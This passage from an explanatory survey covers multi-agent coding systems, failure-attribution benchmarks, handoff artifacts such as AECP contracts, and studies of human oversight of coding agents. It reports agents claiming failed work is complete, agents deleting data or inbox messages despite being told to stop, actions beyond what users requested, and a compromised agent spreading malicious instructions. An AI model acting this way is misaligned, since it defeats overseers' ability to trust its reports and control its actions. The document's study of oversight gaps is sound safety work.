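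The game-building experiment gives this some support. Anthropic tried three ways of organizing the agents: letting them form their own teams, prescribing the types of team, and appointing one agent as chief executive. The choice of structure made much less difference than the choice of model. Anthropic does not say whether training for teamwork caused the differences between models. Such training can make agents too deferential, as OpenAI believes happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

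### Matching the structure to the task

For now, the features of the task are a better guide than the name of the structure.

| Feature of the task | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Each step depends on the result of the last | One agent |
| Several changes affect the same data or rules | One agent, or one owner for each complete feature |
| The parts meet at a stable, well-specified interface | A team divided at that interface |
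| Many places to search, with little effect on each other | Parallel agents, with a way to remove duplicates |
| A side question needs a lot of reading but has a short answer | A subagent that reports back |
| A false finding would be costly | A separate agent that tries to disprove it |
| Different people's private data must stay apart | A separate agent for each person |

Large projects usually have several of these features, so one agent might write the code while others search and check. If a team writes the code, someone still needs to be responsible for the finished product, as the safety lead was in the sepsis experiment.

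When the choice is unclear, trying one agent first takes little effort and shows what kind of help it needs. An agent that fills its context window may benefit from subagents, but one that misreads the request probably needs a clearer request rather than more agents.

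## Which records and handoff documents make failures visible?

Anyone deciding whether to add agents or clarify the request has to find out what went wrong in the last run. Failure attribution, the search for the agent and step responsible, naturally starts with the trace of that run.

### Finding the decisive error

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and some of them are harmless. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore define the cause by asking what would have happened without it. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and adjust everything after it. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

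(i*, t*) = the decisive mistake (i, t) with the smallest t

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12 an agent retrieved a table with the right data. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked one of the films in the table. The wrong answer, five instead of six, appeared only at step 19.

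Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The tasks were real-world questions rather than programming, and many needed web research. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o label the same runs in three ways. The table shows GPT-4o's results with and without access to the right answer, averaged over two kinds of team.

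| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Judge one step at a time, stopping at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the right agent succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, and a different method was best at finding the right step, at 14.2 percent. The 14.2 percent is barely better than guessing, which does fairly well here because many of the logs have ten steps or fewer. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

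The methods were more useful for finding patterns. When the researchers added up the results for all of one team's failures, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most. A company could therefore use such a tool to decide which agent to improve, even if it can't trust the tool's explanation of any single failure.

### The best results of 2026

Newer methods do much better on the same benchmark. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3 percent of runs and the right step in 52.7 percent. It identifies which earlier results each step used, marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces each problem's source and effects. The newer model explains only part of the improvement, since GLM-5.2 found the right step in only 17.9 percent of runs when it read the whole log without DeFA.

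In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same level, 72.3 percent for agents and 50.0 percent for steps, by shortening the log first. They trained a detector on successful runs, used it to pick out the 20 percent of steps that looked most unusual, and gave a language model only those steps and their neighbors.

Two larger benchmarks suggest how far such results generalize. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's developers created its 12,326 failures by planting an error in successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 1,140 long runs that failed without planted errors, including 128 attempts at difficult software issues from SWE-bench Pro. It also proposes RCTA, a method that retrieves the suspicious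 steps along with the instructions the agents had received and checks whether the error was already in those instructions.

| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Average steps per run | Source of the errors | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22.2 | Ordinary runs | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 300 | 7.5 (whole benchmark) | Planted | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
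| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156.3 | Ordinary runs | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The 80.3 percent figure is weak evidence about everyday debugging. The runs in Who&When Pro are short and their errors planted, and even the simple method of reading the whole log at once identified the right step 69.7 percent of the time. LongRCA Bench is closer to the work of coding agents. On its SWE-bench Pro runs, RCTA found the right step 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.8 percent for the best of five other methods. These results were obtained with a fairly small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a sample of 200 runs, stronger models raised RCTA's accuracy only slightly, from 27.0 to at most 31.5 percent.

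Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark's labels. When two people labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and in 38.1 percent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but an answer that differs from the final label may still be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that allows for several expert views of the same failure.

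Definitions of the cause also differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the paper attributes the failure to that agent. Suppose the Sprint Agent in the bar chart example leaves out the period for the average price, and the reviewing agent, which should have checked this, approves the chart. The Sprint Agent caused the failure under the Who&When definition, but the reviewer caused it under the other. The Who&When definition is more useful for correcting the source of an error, and the other for finding the oversight gap that let it through. A team that keeps failure statistics should use one definition consistently.

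### Are complete traces enough?

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they were given. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from full records of 220 failed runs, including each agent's instructions, its other inputs and the system's design. They tested an attribution agent with and without this information.

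| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system design, but no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, but no system design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Complete traces nearly doubled the share of failure-causing steps that the agent identified, but it still missed about 70 percent of them. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step, to test whether a change would have helped, raised accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. These tests also gave the agent the correct answer to the original task, which a team often lacks when its software fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a complete record of a run does not establish why it failed, because the same trace can support several explanations.

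Records also need to show how an agent used what it received. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly found that the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A record showing only that the agent relied on the program's output would not show which of them was wrong.

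BLADE therefore examines individual handoffs. For each one, a model judges whether the recipient used the source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it. Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,228 failed runs. Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but adding the model's judgments raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where they made the comparison. On three of the four sets, checking the 13 to 23 percent of handoffs that seemed most relevant worked at least as well as checking all of them.

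A full trace, including each agent's inputs, is worth keeping, but it is mainly useful after a failure. Documents that agents exchange during the work can reveal a problem earlier if someone compares them with something else.

### Specifications and plans

A specification states what the software should do, so a reviewer can use it to spot work that departs from the request and to decide which of two incompatible versions is right. In *The Specification Gap*, an agent could merge two conflicting halves of a class well only when it had the full specification. A written safety specification also helped the teams in the sepsis experiment.

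Everyone relies on the specification, so if it contains an error, every later document may match it and still be wrong. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, errors in shared material did the most damage.

A plan turns the specification into instructions for particular agents. *LongRCA Bench* provides some evidence of how often these instructions are at fault. Human annotators traced the original error to an instruction passed at a handoff in 41 of 80 sampled failed runs on software and command-line tasks. The labelling rules favor this result, because an agent that carries out a wrong instruction without correcting it does not count as the cause. Even so, about half of the failures in the sample would have been visible in the instructions before the recipient acted.

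Keeping the instructions may also help find the cause of a failure later. RCTA's accuracy on the 200-run sample fell from 28.0 to 24.5 percent when the researchers removed the instructions from its evidence, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Barrak's structured handoffs kept a similar record of each stage.

### Checking each document against the earlier ones

Misunderstandings often arise when one agent rewrites another's document. *RTADev* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a request for an app that lets users enlarge or shrink a picture sticker. The project manager agent wrote that the program should adjust the sticker "to a suitable size", and the programmer agent then fixed the size at 300 by 300. This was a reasonable reading of the plan, but it was not what the user wanted.

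RTADev tries to catch such changes of meaning at each handoff. Five agents work in sequence, as product manager, architect, project manager, programmer and test engineer. Each new document goes through the following steps:

1. The agent that wrote the document sends it to every agent that worked before it.
2. Each earlier agent compares the document with its own, using a list of specific questions. For example, the product manager checks whether the code implements every function in the requirements, and the architect checks whether it uses the agreed data structures.
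3. If all of them approve, the document goes into a shared store of approved work, which later agents build on.
4. If any of them objects, the objectors discuss the problem among themselves and revise their comments.
5. The author writes a new version, and the checks start again until the document passes or the process reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

In the sticker example, the product manager would compare the plan with its own requirement that users can change the size, and should notice that the plan no longer mentions it. Liu and colleagues use specific questions because they expect unreliable answers if they only ask a model whether two documents agree. Only the agents that object join the discussion, which limits the number of messages.

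Liu and colleagues tested RTADev on 120 software tasks and report that more of the resulting programs ran and that they were more complete. However, no agent works before the product manager, so only the user can check the requirements document, and the user's participation is optional. If the product manager misreads the request and nobody corrects it, the later checks will enforce the misreading. The checks may also miss an error that all the agents share, especially if the agents run on the same model.

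### Interface contracts and AECP

An interface contract specifies how one piece of code may use another, including function names, the arguments functions accept and the form of the data they return. Contracts address mismatches in these details. Such mismatches were common in ParallACT's complementary tasks.

When agents agree on an interface in a message, nothing ensures that their code matches it. In October 2026, researchers at Amazon and the University of Central Florida published *AECP*, which describes the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol. The protocol replaces messages with two kinds of structured record, which the harness stores and acts on.

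A team of agents that communicated through ordinary messages worked on 104 programming tasks. By a language model's estimate, 26.8 percent of the team's tokens went to exploring code that another agent had already explored, and 22.2 percent went to rework caused by incompatible decisions at the boundaries between modules. AECP has a record for each of these two problems.

A Knowledge Artifact contains a finding and the part of the code it concerns. For example, an agent might record that the function `getUserProfile` returns nothing for a user who does not exist. When another agent opens that code, the harness adds the finding to what the agent sees. The artifact's author can attach a small executable check, called a witness. If the witness runs and contradicts the finding, the harness does not publish the finding. If there is no witness or the harness cannot run it, the finding is labeled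 "unchecked".

A Contract Artifact describes the interface of a module, and AECP uses it as follows:

1. A lead agent divides the program into modules, lists which ones depend on each other and gives each module one owner.
2. The owner declares the module's interface before writing the code.
3. The harness creates placeholder functions with the declared names and arguments, so that other agents can write code that uses them.
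4. When the owner submits the finished module, the harness compares it with the contract without running it. It rejects the module if it can prove a mismatch, such as a missing argument or a function that is still a placeholder.
5. If the owner changes the contract, the harness identifies the agents that use the changed parts. They can't finish their own tasks until they have read the new version.

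For each item, the check in step 4 reports a match, a mismatch, or no decision. The harness makes no decision when it would have to run the code to tell whether the item matches, and leaves that item to the agents' tests.

### What AECP gained and what it cost

The experiments used five models and three benchmarks in which agents build a Python project from a written description. The researchers compared AECP with a single agent, a team that exchanged ordinary messages, and a team whose members worked in separate copies of the code that a manager merged. Each team had three workers and the same plan. The scores are the average share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed. The two figures marked "about" come from the relative improvements the paper reports.

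| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Team with ordinary messages | about 41% |
| Single agent | 47.1% |
| Team with separate copies and a manager | about 48% |
| AECP | 52.1% |

AECP took 16.5 percent less time than the team with messages and 24.9 percent less than the team with a manager. It used 46 percent more tokens than the single agent and scored five points higher. With Claude Opus 4.8, that gain nearly disappeared. AECP scored 70 percent to the single agent's 71 on one benchmark, and 68 percent to its 65 on another. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

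One agent did best on the smallest projects. When the lead agent could choose the number of workers, it assigned a single worker to 39 of 104 tasks. The average time was 18.6 percent lower than when it always used three workers, and the average score was the same.

In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, the harness rejected 16 percent of the submitted modules for violating their contracts, and 54 percent of the tasks had at least one violation. The agents used about 36 percent of the findings the harness delivered, according to a language model that read the traces. Findings that had passed a witness check made up 71 percent of those delivered but 88 percent of those used, which implies that agents used about 45 percent of the checked findings and 15 percent of the unchecked ones. The agents may have trusted the checked findings more, or findings that are easy to check may be more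 useful.

It is unclear how much of the higher score came from the contracts, because AECP and the team with messages differ in the whole protocol, including the placeholders and the delivery of findings. The researchers added the two kinds of record one at a time, but they did this to see where AECP saved tokens. A rejected module had departed from its contract, but it was not necessarily wrong, since the contract may have been what needed to change.

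When agents could send messages, a compromised agent passed malicious instructions to its teammates in 19 of 20 cases. AECP also stopped this by removing the messages. The researchers did not test malicious instructions inside the records.

The main weakness of a contract is that it doesn't specify behavior. In the stock price example, a contract for `set_many` would specify its name and argument, and agent B's function would match it while leaving old prices in the saved copies. A Knowledge Artifact would have a better chance of preventing this bug. If agent A recorded the rule about deleting saved copies there, the harness would show it to any agent that later opened the code for prices. Agent A would still have to realize that the rule was worth recording, and agent B would have to follow it.

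### Tests and pull-request descriptions

Tests expose wrong behavior most directly, because the harness can run them without relying on anyone's description of the code. But they can mislead when the same agent writes the code and the tests, because both may contain the same misunderstanding, as in the bar chart example. The V-Model teams' own tests, for instance, seem to have missed most of the problems that people found.

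Tests avoid some of this if a different agent writes them from the request before anyone writes the code, but they still cover only the cases that agent considered. According to research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), passing tests are also weak evidence that a change respects a project's design. For example, a function can return the right result but use a library that the team is trying to remove.

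Comparing a pull-request description with the actual changes can expose promised work that is missing from the code and changes that the description leaves out. This comparison would have exposed the missing parameter in the CooperBench example, but the agent's partner couldn't see the code.

Reviewers can miss failures when they read a description of the code instead of the code itself. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often report failed work as complete, and in experiments by Huang and colleagues, a false comment was enough to get faulty code accepted. Even an accurate description doesn't guarantee that the work meets the requirements, since an agent can accurately describe a feature that nobody asked for.

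### Do context files match the code?

Most coding tools also read a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. This file is a handoff to every future agent and usually describes where things are in the project and what rules to follow. Because an agent has no memory of earlier sessions, it has little reason to doubt the file.

Ghimire and Damian checked 3,602 of these files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They checked 41,090 statements that a file or folder exists and 184 rules about dependencies, such as "the GUI must not import cmk/base". A language model found the rules and converted them into a form a program could check. People then reviewed the results.

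| | Locations of files and folders | Dependency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 41,090 | 184 |
| Not matching the code, by automatic check | 5.3% | 29% |
| Wrong, after human review | about 2.2% | at least 17% |

The descriptions of locations were about as accurate as those in README files, which people write for other people. Developers or agents corrected or removed 61 percent of the statements that became outdated, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been outdated for a median of 59 days when the study's data ended. The study followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so the long-term results could be worse.

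The rules were less reliable. Reviewers confirmed that the code already violated 33 of the 184 rules (18 percent) when they were written, so the problem was not that the rules had gone out of date. For 26 of these rules, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One file prohibited importing a certain library in business code, although the code already did so in 107 places. The true share is probably higher, since the automatic check missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that it passed.

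Many of these rules describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. An agent that reads both the rule and the code gets conflicting guidance and cannot tell that a migration is under way. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, a rule could state that 107 uses of the old library remain and that new code must not add more.

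It is unclear whether inaccurate rules cause many failures. There were only 5 new violations in 1,728 commits that showed signs of an agent's help, and 9 in 5,752 others. The rate was higher in the first group, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The studies that Ghimire and Damian review also disagree about whether context files help agents. One found that project overviews did not help, and another found that the most useful instructions were prohibitions, such as a rule against changing unrelated code.

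### Records of decisions

A decision record states what a team decided and why. It can expose a change that reverses a deliberate choice, which the code and its tests may not reveal. Without one, an agent may replace an odd-looking workaround that was there for a good reason.

The important part of a change record is the reason for the change. In experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents overwrote each other's work more often when they could see the edit history. The history showed what had changed but not that someone else had wanted the change. A line such as "sorting ignores capitalization because another user asked for it" might have prevented some of the overwriting, though the researchers did not test this.

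Ghimire and Damian cite studies finding that decision records are rare in open-source projects and that 74 percent of the instructions in agents' rule files give no reason. They also cite evidence that language models are good at detecting violations of recorded decisions when the decision is visible in the code. Decisions about cost or legal risk often aren't visible there, so a person may have to check for violations of them.

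### Rewriting a vague handoff

Agent A finishes work on the stock price program and reports, "Added caching for prices. Lookups are much faster and all tests pass." The message may be true, but the recipient can't tell what to check. The table shows a better version, written before A has any information about B's function for changing many prices at once. For each field, the last column gives an error that someone might plant in the project to test that field.

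| Field | What agent A writes | Planted error that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change | `price_of` saves each price after the first lookup. `set_price` deletes the saved copy. | The line that deletes the saved copy is missing from `set_price`. |
| Assumptions | Only `set_price` changes prices in the database. | Agent B adds `set_many`, which also changes prices. |
| Evidence | All 12 tests in `test_prices.py` passed on commit 4f2a. One reads a price, changes it and reads it again. | A edited the code after running the tests, and the edit broke it. |
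| Unknowns | I did not check whether other programs write to the database. | A nightly import updates prices directly. |
| Owner | The coordinator will test the combined program after merging A's and B's work. | Nobody runs that test, because A and B each expect the other to do it. |

Each field gives the recipient something specific to check. A reviewer who compares the change field with the code will find that the deletion is missing. Agent B, or a coordinator who reads both handoffs, can see that `set_many` contradicts A's assumption. The commit number in the evidence field will not match the latest version of the code, so someone needs to run the tests again. The entry under unknowns shows a person or another agent where to look for the nightly import, but they still have to find it.

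The owner field prevents gaps in responsibility between agents, whereas the other fields reveal faults in the code. If it is empty or names an agent whose session has ended, no one is available to run the combined test. The sepsis experiment showed that teams are less likely to test a complete program when no one is responsible for doing so.

The assumptions field probably deserves the most attention. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites a finding that most failures of command-line coding agents come from errors of knowledge, such as acting on a false premise. Xia and colleagues' message about a change worked because it corrected such a premise. But their message was accurate and complete, and an agent writing its own handoff may leave out the fact its reader needs.

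This format is illustrative and untested, and some errors would get past all five fields. Suppose the user wanted live prices, but agent A interpreted the request as asking for yesterday's closing prices and did not identify any other reading. A would not list its interpretation as an assumption or an unknown. Its change would match its description, and its tests would pass. Someone who understands what the user wanted would have to compare the change with the original request to find the mistake.

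Longer handoffs take time to write and read, and a form can encourage agents to fill every field with something plausible. One assumption that the recipient can check is better than a long list of obvious ones. Where possible, the harness should add the commit number and test results itself, since an agent can report them wrongly.

| Artifact | Failures it can expose | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
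| Complete trace | The step where an error began, and how it spread | Several explanations may fit; long logs are hard to analyze |
| Specification | Work that departs from the request; the wrong side of a conflict | Its own errors mislead everyone |
| Plan | Missing requirements and wrong instructions, before anyone writes code | May faithfully carry out a misread request |
| Interface contract | Wrong names, arguments and data formats; use of an outdated interface | Wrong behavior behind a correct interface |
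| Tests | Wrong behavior in the cases they cover | Misunderstandings shared with the code's author; untested combinations |
| Pull-request description | Promised work that is missing; unmentioned changes | False reports of success; accurate accounts of the wrong feature |
| Context file | Code in the wrong place; new violations of project rules | Rules that describe a planned design as if it already existed |
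| Decision record | Changes that reverse a deliberate choice | Unrecorded decisions and missing reasons |
| Five-field handoff | False assumptions, outdated test results and work without an owner | Assumptions that the agent does not know it is making |

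## How well do people oversee coding agents today?

A handoff document can expose a failure only if someone reads it carefully. Since 2025, researchers have learned a fair amount about how people check coding agents, but almost all of it concerns one developer working with one agent.

### What 17 experienced developers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of the developers used agents every day. The researchers work at Microsoft and recruited 12 of the developers there, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. They identified four kinds of oversight.

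Developers exercise some control before the task starts. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another kept improving a file of basic instructions about the project. Several developers still felt they had little control over what the agent did. One used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

The second kind is joint planning, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide the work into small pieces that can be tested separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent working alone made an important technical decision in one part of the project, lost track of it hours later and decided differently elsewhere. The main difficulty is knowing how much detail to give. Another developer explained that if you ask for a route from X to Y with a break at T, the agent may write code for exactly that trip,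 when good code would let the user set the length of the break.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched agents work. They relied on clues, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and that the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

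The developers discussed later review more than any other kind of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when making integration decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code, and because any fix by an agent might have changed something else, so they had to read everything again.

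To save time, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One shipped a feature in Go, a language that developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

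The second shortcut is only as reliable as the tests. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. This is hard to guarantee, especially when an agent writes the tests.

These are self-reports from heavy users at well-funded companies, and the interviews are more than a year old. The division into before, during and after the work partly follows the interview questions.

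### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal after ten months, and review changed considerably.

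| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

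If these figures share a starting point, pull requests with no human review increased about ninefold, while those with a written comment increased by about two-thirds. Reviewers therefore did more detailed reviewing, but far less than the new code required.

He and colleagues measured elapsed time, not time spent reading. They found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and received about 9 percent more human comments. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge and 114 at its peak. Times across all pull requests recovered sooner, mainly because many now bypassed human reviewers.

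The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not rise. This suggests that sudden, obvious failures did not become more common, but the share of reverts misses several kinds of defect. Developers can revert a faulty change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change. They also often fix a fault with a new change instead. If customers of the stock price program reported old prices, for example, a developer would probably add the missing deletion to `set_many` and leave both original changes in place. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never cause a revert.

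The number of reverts and bug fixes can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. Reverts per developer grew about 1.4-fold, less than pull requests did. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-authored code, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin.

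This was one enthusiastic company with no limits on AI spending, but reviewers elsewhere report a similar increase in work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI close without any explicit review.

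AI can help developers review code as well as write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. But 89 percent checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid, which adds work, and the study found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling so many changes.

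### How often do users approve, and how often do they interrupt?

Coding tools can ask permission before an agent runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. A perfectly careful user would do the same if only 3 percent of requests were bad, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents.

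Coding agents take many actions without asking a person for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of command-line users have written standing rules that allow shell commands, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

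*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. They were more careful with risky requests, and 76.6 percent said they paid extra attention when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges.

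In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Code review cannot reveal actions that leave the code unchanged, such as the deletion of the PocketOS database. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more.

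*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and responded with a correction, a rejection or a failure report in another 45.7 percent. They therefore oversaw the agent mostly after it had finished a turn, as the developers at Microsoft did. This works well for faulty code, which a user can reject, but it is too late to prevent a deletion.

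### How many mistakes do people catch?

In the largest test of human approvals, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

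The same article announces that an automated check will replace most permission requests by default, so Anthropic had an interest in the result. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own projects. The 13.6 percent figure is a poor estimate for everyday work, but the decline over a session fits what users report about themselves.

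*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on each action approved about 40 percent of these seven actions. They did better than the testers, possibly because they saw only 18 requests, written in plain language.

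Other participants could set rules in advance, such as never letting the agent spend money. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, and they usually said yes. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some may have been happy with the extra help, though it counted as overreach in the experiment.

Neither experiment tested code review, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of how many planted bugs people find in agent-written code. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and their most common concern, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

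The nearest evidence comes from a benchmark for AI reviewers, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which uses 1,800 review tasks built around bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2 percent of those that people found only afterward. The second figure may be lower because bugs that people miss in review are harder for anyone to see in a single pull request. The agent still found most of them, so agents and people can complement each other. The benchmark cannot show what share of all bugs people or agents catch, because it leaves out bugs that nobody ever found.

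### Why an approval can fail as a check

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can make a faulty system look safe and shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch its errors. The policies did not concern programming, but the same thing can happen when a developer approves an agent's work, for at least four reasons.

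Users who review an agent's actions may lack the information they need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

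The reviewer may lack time. In 80 of the same reports, users had let the agent act without asking permission, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. One participant in Salerno and colleagues' study said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a reviewer with twice the usual load could either delay everyone or approve more changes without comment.

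A reviewer may lack the power to stop an agent's action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective review gate from an advisory review, in which a person can record a rejection and the action can still go ahead. A team can test which kind it has by rejecting a harmless action and seeing whether it happens anyway. An instruction to the agent is not an effective gate either, as the PocketOS and Replit deletions showed. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

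Finally, approving can become a habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A tool that learned from tired users' clicks would ask for approval less often even though its actions were no safer.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Asking the user to approve more actions gives them more chances to stop the agent, but it also takes time and encourages approving out of habit. Fuller explanations take longer to read.

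*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval is only a formality, the agent is in effect more independent than the official policy allows. The paper suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting a faulty proposal, blocked so that it cannot do harm, to see whether the reviewer notices. A company would learn much more from these measurements than from a count of signed approvals.

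### What is known about overseeing teams

There is very little evidence about people who supervise several agents at once, even though subagents are common. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 48 percent of Claude Code sessions used at least one. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of subagents' work and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". This is one person's impression, but it is among the few direct statements on the subject.

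*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was below 30 percent for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. But this group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents left any trace in the data, so agents cannot account for the whole gap. A formal review is also only a rough sign that someone paid attention.

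Most of the problems found with one agent will probably be worse with several. By the fiftieth permission request, Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5 percent of dangerous commands. A user whose agent asks for permission every five minutes would reach the fiftieth request after about four hours. With five such agents, the user would reach it in 50 minutes and would also have to remember what each agent was doing.

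Teams of agents also create failures that a reviewer can't catch by checking any single change on its own. In the stock price example, a careful reviewer could correctly conclude that each agent's change works and still miss the bug. Nobody seems to have planted a fault like this in a team's work and measured how often the person in charge finds it.

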